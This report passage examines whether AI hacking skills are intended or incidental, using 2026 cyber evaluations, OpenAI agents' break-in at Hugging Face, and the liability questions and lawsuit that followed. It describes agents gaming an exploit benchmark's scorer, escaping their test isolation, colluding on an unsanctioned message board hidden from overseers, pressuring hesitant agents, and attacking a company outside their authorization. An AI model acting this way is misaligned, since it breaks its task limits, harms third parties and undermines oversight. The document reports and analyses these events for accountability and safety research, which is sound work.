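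The security company Irregular tested Astra separately. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reported that the model succeeded on all of Irregular's exercises in finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and on all its exercises in attacking networks, up from 94 per cent. But Astra did not succeed against fully hardened targets, which seems to conflict with OpenAI's findings. Both results could be accurate, since the two companies used different targets and experts directed OpenAI's hardest tests, but the difference shows that "hardened" has no agreed meaning.

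The AI Security Institute then tried a harder network, Zero Energy, which it had built after Mythos Preview completed the institute's earlier simulation. The earlier network was small and weakly defended, and its designers had planted a route for the attacker. Zero Energy has stronger security controls and, according to *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), no planted route, so a model has to find a way in that the designers didn't know about.

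The institute reported on 1 December, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), that both Astra models had succeeded in every completed run and GPT-5.6 Sol in none. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) puts the number of runs for GPT-6.2 Astra at 12. If its true success rate were below 78 per cent, 12 successes in a row would happen less than one time in twenty. The quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

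The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, and a mistake in the setup gave the models a head start. Nobody was defending the network, so the simulation measured the skills in which Astra had advanced but not its ability to evade detection. That was the one skill in Irregular's tests that hardly improved between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra, going from 51 to 52 per cent.

Even so, the result surprised the people who built the test. Shanklin (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, reports that the institute had expected the test to hold "for a lot longer". By then OpenAI had been training models to find flaws for at least ten months, had security products to sell, and had announced that Astra was its most dangerous model for hacking. The skill itself was therefore foreseen, but it came sooner than expected, as with Minerva.

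Astra's hacking skill is therefore poor evidence for the by-product argument. General improvement may have produced most of it, as it seems to have for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, but OpenAI has not published a comparison that would separate the two causes. Mythos Preview is a better example because Anthropic made a specific statement about its training, though how good an example it is depends on whether that statement is complete.

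### Limits of the developers' accounts

Developers publish so little about their training tasks that outsiders can't determine whether a model's skill at exploits came from training on exploitation, even if they test the finished model thoroughly.

Anthropic also had reasons to prefer its own description. A company looks less responsible for a hacking skill it didn't intend than for one it trained for. Attributing the skill to general improvement also makes the model sound more powerful, which would appeal to customers and to the investors who bought Anthropic's shares seven months later. And it supports the company's warning that other developers will soon have similar models whether they want them or not, which is part of its case for preparing defences quickly.

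OpenAI had the opposite incentive. It was selling security products, so it had reason to advertise that it had trained GPT-5.3-Codex for security work. It described the aim as identifying vulnerabilities, which sounds defensive, and Anthropic similarly wrote of helping "cyber defenders". Both descriptions may be honest, but they cover the part of the skill that a company would most like to have intended. Even if two companies had used identical exercises, one could have described the resulting skill as a by-product and the other as an intended feature.

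Anthropic's statement is unlikely to have been simply false. Many employees would have known if it were, and the company had openly described its security training six months earlier, when it could have kept quiet. The statement is also embarrassing in one respect, since it amounts to admitting that Anthropic's ordinary work had produced a skill it considered too dangerous to release. Moonshot, a rival with no interest in helping Anthropic, ran an experiment suggesting that general training can produce most of the effect Anthropic attributes to it.

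The doubt is mainly about the word "explicitly". It rules out a programme to teach the model to write exploits, but not exercises in finding flaws, competition problems that happen to involve breaking into something, or ordinary programming tasks in which the quickest way to earn a reward is to get around a restriction. Any of these could have taught the model a good deal about exploitation, and the people who chose them might sincerely have had another purpose.

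An outside reviewer could narrow this down without publishing any secrets. The reviewer would need the list of training tasks, a count of those that involve security, and the model's exploit scores at several points in training. Anthropic's explanation would be well supported if the scores rose steadily while the model trained on unrelated programming, but not if they rose mainly after a batch of security exercises. The obvious place to start is the weeks between the early and April versions of Mythos Preview, because the two versions differ sharply.

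## The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face and the question of responsibility

Outsiders know more about what OpenAI's agents did in one incident than about how any company trains its models. After the agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spend six days on its premises. They studied about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and the reasoning the agents wrote as they worked. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports the findings.

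### What the agents did

OpenAI was running the exploit-writing test ExploitGym on several models and had reduced their usual refusals of hacking requests for the test. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each with its own task and supposedly isolated from the rest. About 95 per cent of the agents that later took part in the attack were copies of a research model that OpenAI called "highly-persistent". The others were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale.

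Between 30 and 40 per cent of the tasks can't be solved as intended, and agents given those tasks began looking for ways to cheat. On 8 July one of them started leaving messages for others in a shared internal system. About 1,200 agents eventually used this unsanctioned message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task. They did not rely on this method because they had concluded from the paper describing the test that the scorer would also check how they obtained their answers. OpenAI's version had no such check, so they could have received full marks immediately. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior, reasoning*, an online post about the findings, pointed out that the published test does include such a check, which makes their mistake reasonable.

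Hundreds of agents then worked on making a cheat look legitimate, and the attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work. About 700 joined in. The investigators examined 100 that had joined during the busiest hour, and 97 had shown interest in information about the scorer. Getting this information seemed to be the main motive for about 60 per cent, while about 30 per cent were mainly after solutions or other agents' records. These figures are rough. The investigators had too much text to read, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol to classify the motives, even though copies of that model had taken part in the attack. They had no time to check the results in detail.

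Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote in its reasoning, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." At least one refused to take part, but over 90 per cent of those already established on the board joined. The attack faded on 12 July, when a large group of agents stopped running for reasons the investigators couldn't determine. Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day.

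### What the group could do

The agents organised themselves quickly. Some became coordinators, and nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that traced back to a single coordinator. The agents set up personal mailboxes and rules for pausing risky actions. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, they began signing important messages cryptographically.

METR thinks the group reached several results that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. The clearest case is the group's experiments on the scorer. An agent's run ends when it submits its work, so a lone agent cannot learn from what the scorer does next. On the board, agents with little time left submitted their work in ways that sent information back to the others. Some gave up their own chance of passing to do so, and others pressured those that hesitated. Even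 a more skilled agent could not have run these experiments alone, because one agent has to submit its work and another has to use the result.

The investigators are less sure about the other results because they did not test how hard each one was. During the period the investigators studied, the group never found a general way to fool the scorer, and some of the coordination may have been a distraction.

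It's also unclear whether the break-in itself needed a group. The same agent found working Hugging Face credentials and, a day later, the first way into the company's systems. A different agent then gained deeper access. Each of these steps was one agent's work, but sharing meant that nobody had to repeat it. A simplified calculation shows how much difference that can make. Suppose an attack has ten steps, and any one agent has a 0.5 per cent chance of finding each. A single agent has practically no chance of finding all ten. If 700 agents try, the chance that at least one finds a given step is

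1 − (1 − 0.005)<sup>700</sup> ≈ 0.97.

If the agents share every discovery, the group's chance of completing the attack is about 0.97<sup>10</sup>, or 74 per cent. Without sharing, a single agent has to find every step by itself, and all 700 will almost certainly fail.

Copies of one model tend to get stuck in the same places, so the real gain would be smaller. A developer that tests its agents one at a time could still badly underestimate what they can do together. But according to Epoch AI's retrospective, single models could already take over a simulated company network, so one agent with enough time might have broken into Hugging Face alone.

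### Breunig's argument

In *Who Taught the Models to Do That?*, Breunig (2026) objects to news coverage that dwells on the agents and leaves out the people who trained them. He argues that developers deliberately built the abilities behind the attack. As evidence, he quotes an OpenAI job listing for a team training "persistent, proactive intelligence" that can operate computers and collaborate "with people and other agents".

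For persistence, Breunig cites the launches of Anthropic's Claude 4 and of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which OpenAI trained to continue long tasks after compressing its record of earlier work. For coordination, he cites Anthropic's 2025 description of a research system in which a model saves its plan to memory and assigns tasks to other models. Anthropic later advertised that Claude Opus 4.6 could divide a complex task and run several helpers in parallel, and OpenAI told customers that GPT-5.6 could coordinate agents similarly.

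His evidence on note-taking is weaker. Developers deliberately train models to reason in writing before they answer. But in one of his examples, researchers restricted a Qwen model's usual reasoning, and the model moved its reasoning into comments in its code, which nobody had designed it to do. That looks like a by-product of the training, and the first messages on the board may be one too.

Breunig's documents are also about products, while most of the attackers were copies of a prototype. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the company never intended to release the prototype. OpenAI had METR remove some details of how it trained and used the model, and it excluded the origins of the behaviour from the investigation. Breunig's documents are therefore good evidence of what OpenAI wants from its agents in general, but only indirect evidence about this model.

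The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI found its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their own environment. This could have happened without anyone intending it, because automatic checks score only the result. OpenAI may therefore have taught its agents to break out of their environment while trying to teach them something else.

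### Newport's reading and OpenAI's account

A month before METR's report, the computer scientist Newport (2026) argued in *Did OpenAI’s New Model “Go Rogue”?* that nothing very surprising had happened. He wrote that language models often propose odd plans, that the software around them carries the plans out, and that systems in such a test are meant to get past network restrictions and break into servers. He blamed OpenAI's "sloppiness", citing a Financial Times report that the company had used increasingly aggressive training methods to catch up with Anthropic and had received a warning about a possible "breakaway hacking incident". Staff were reportedly unsurprised when one occurred.

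Newport and Epoch AI agree about the skill involved, and OpenAI's later disclosures support his charge of carelessness. But he pictured one system following one plan to steal stored answers. He couldn't have known about the message board or the hundreds of agents. He also makes the attack sound closer to the assignment than it was. Each agent had been told to use only one specified flaw and warned that other approaches would fail.

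OpenAI presents the attack as a failure of both behaviour and containment. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* says the models took actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks" while operating under reduced safeguards. Breunig and OpenAI disagree less than they seem to, because he is mostly explaining where the abilities came from and the company is explaining how the agents used them. The grades of intention introduced at the start of the report can be applied to each ingredient separately:

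| Ingredient | Grade that fits best | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking skill | Aimed at, at least in part | OpenAI had trained released models to find flaws since February or earlier. The prototype's training is secret. |
| Persistence | Aimed at | OpenAI advertised it in products and recruited staff to improve it. |
| Tool use | Aimed at | Customers pay for agents that can operate computers. |
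| Coordination | Aimed at, for teams that a user sets up | An OpenAI researcher told METR that agents had learned to collaborate in some training tasks. |
| Choice of target | The general risk was foreseen, but probably not this target | The company had reportedly received a warning about a breakaway attack. |
| Collective action by isolated agents | Foreseeable, though perhaps not on this scale | Agents had used unsanctioned message boards in training since May. |

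Even if the first four rows are right, the result could still have been unintended, because the parts a developer wants can combine in unwanted ways. Six ingredients can form 57 combinations of two or more, and no company could test every one in every setting.

This reply is weaker than it looks, because OpenAI meant several of these parts to work together. The company sells programmers agents that persist, use tools and divide work with other agents, and adding hacking skill makes such agents useful for security work. OpenAI did not intend agents to use this combination against an outside company, or to team up with agents they were not supposed to reach. The reply is therefore right about the attack, and perhaps about the group, but not about the individual skills.

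Developers also had reason to expect models to cheat on impossible tasks. Breunig notes that when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it described a test that used impossible programming tasks to measure whether a model would admit defeat or try to game the test. ExploitGym's makers had published an estimate of how many of their tasks were impossible. Anyone who put these two facts together could have predicted widespread cheating, though not necessarily an attack on another company.

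Bengio and colleagues give three conditions for losing control of an AI system: capability, propensity and opportunity. OpenAI had largely built the capability on purpose. It had apparently strengthened the propensity by accident, through faulty rewards, and a leaky test environment provided the opportunity. The incident is therefore weak evidence that dangerous skills emerge without anyone wanting them, except perhaps for skills that a group has collectively.

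### Four states of mind

Courts have long had to judge degrees of intent, and the Model Penal Code, an American template for criminal law published in 1962, distinguishes four states of mind. The last column of the table lists what someone would have to show about OpenAI's staff to establish each one.

| State of mind | Plain meaning | What it would mean here |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Acting in order to bring about the result | They ran the test so that agents would attack an outside company |
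| Knowledge | Being practically certain that the result will follow | They were almost sure of such an attack and went ahead anyway |
| Recklessness | Knowing of a substantial and unjustified risk, and taking it | They knew agents could get out and continued without adequate protection |
| Negligence | Failing to notice such a risk when a reasonable person would have | They missed signs that a careful company would have caught |

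Purpose corresponds to aiming at a result, and negligence to missing something foreseeable. The Code splits the grade in between, "foreseen and accepted", into knowledge and recklessness, according to how likely the result seemed. An engineer who puts the chance of an attack at 5 per cent doesn't "know" that it will happen, but may still be reckless if the harm would be serious and a precaution would be easy to take.

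Civil courts ask about negligence more often than about the other three. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand suggested a formula for it. A person is negligent to omit a precaution when

*B* < *P* × *L*,

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* the chance of harm without it, and *L* the size of the harm. If pausing a test costs $5 million and prevents a 10 per cent chance of $100 million in damage, a company that doesn't pause is negligent. If the chance is only 2 per cent, it isn't. A company can't escape by never estimating *P*, because the court asks what a reasonable company would have estimated.

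### What OpenAI knew

The Next Web reports that in late May an internal team saw models reaching the open internet from their test environment, and that an alert in June did not stop the evaluation. According to METR, agents gained administrator control of a shared internal system on 26 June. On 4 July their traffic caused an outage, and OpenAI opened a security investigation. The company paused some evaluations, worked on the weakness that had given the agents control, and replaced the system with a fresh copy. It approved a restart on 7 July, and the new message board appeared the next day.

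Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says the company did not know that its agents were attacking Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says OpenAI missed several signs that models were breaking out of their test environments and failed to act on others. Both can be true, because OpenAI could have had warning that its models were breaking out without knowing that they were attacking Hugging Face.

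The pause in early July can support either side. It shows that OpenAI had noticed part of the danger, which makes a claim of ignorance harder to believe, but also that the company tried to fix the problem. The people who approved the restart look careless at worst if they honestly believed the repair was enough, but reckless if they knew that agents had other ways out. A court would need to know who had seen the warnings from May and June, and whether those people could have stopped the tests.

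### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it alleges, OpenAI knew the models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also says OpenAI had assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control, but learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later.

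The complaint alleges more than one state of mind. It accuses OpenAI of "knowingly developing" advanced models without adequate safeguards, but a company can know that its safeguards are weak without knowing that an attack will follow. It also alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs of escape, which suggests recklessness if OpenAI ignored them and negligence if it missed them.

California may not have to choose between them, because this is a civil case about unfair competition and public nuisance. Under the state's unfair competition law, a business can be liable regardless of what it intended. Nuisance law is less settled. In a 2017 lead paint case, a California appeals court held manufacturers liable because they had promoted the paint while knowing of the danger. No court has yet decided how that reasoning applies to a company testing its own AI.

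Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. Bonta called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents", according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). The complaint says OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Only the incidents that OpenAI knew of before July can show that it should have expected this one. Later ones are relevant to whether a court should order changes now.

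OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit singles the company out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports since the attack, strengthened its safeguards, and set up a framework for recognising when agents depart from their instructions.

The point about other laboratories could also hurt OpenAI, because if they had all identified the problem before July, it was foreseeable. OpenAI could still argue that it had been as careful as its competitors, but courts don't always accept an industry's habits as the standard. In 1932 Learned Hand held that two tugboats were unseaworthy because they had no working radios to receive storm warnings, although few tugs carried them at the time. The court in California's case has yet to rule on any of the state's allegations.

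### Rules that do not depend on intention

Some rules apply whatever a company intended. Under American law, for example, people who use explosives usually have to pay for the damage they cause, however careful they were. The European Union's AI Act instead places duties on developers before any harm occurs.

The Act imposes extra duties on the developer of a general-purpose model with "systemic risk". A model belongs to this class if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic. Researchers often estimate the number of operations as 6 × *N* × *D*, where *N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of tokens of training data. By this estimate, training a model with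 100 billion weights takes about 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations on 15 trillion tokens, just below the threshold, and 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> on 20 trillion tokens, which is above it.

The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, though it may argue that its model is an exception. If the model stays in the class, the developer has to test it, reduce its systemic risks, secure it against theft and report serious incidents. These duties are the same whether or not the developer intended the model to have a hazardous skill. A regulator therefore doesn't have to settle what Anthropic meant by saying it had not "explicitly" trained Mythos Preview to write exploits.

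But computing power is only a rough guide to danger. Moonshot's two versions of Kimi K3.1 Pro presumably needed similar amounts, but the one trained without security material failed twice as many exploit tasks. The definition of high-impact capabilities also changes as the most advanced models improve, so an older model could fall outside it while remaining just as good at hacking. The presumption would still cover that model if its training had used enough computing power.

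The Next Web points out a larger gap in Europe's reporting rules, which may not cover the model that carried out most of the attack. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or prototyping before they are put on the market. GPT-5.6 Sol was on the market, but it accounted for only about 5 per cent of the agents involved. The Act's coverage can therefore depend on whether a developer has put a model on the market, even if it doesn't depend on what the developer wanted the model to learn.

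The developer's state of mind matters again when the Commission considers a penalty. The Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but only if the developer broke the rules intentionally or negligently. It must then decide whether a company meant to skip a test or leave an incident unreported. That is usually easier to establish from company records than which skills the company wanted a model to learn.
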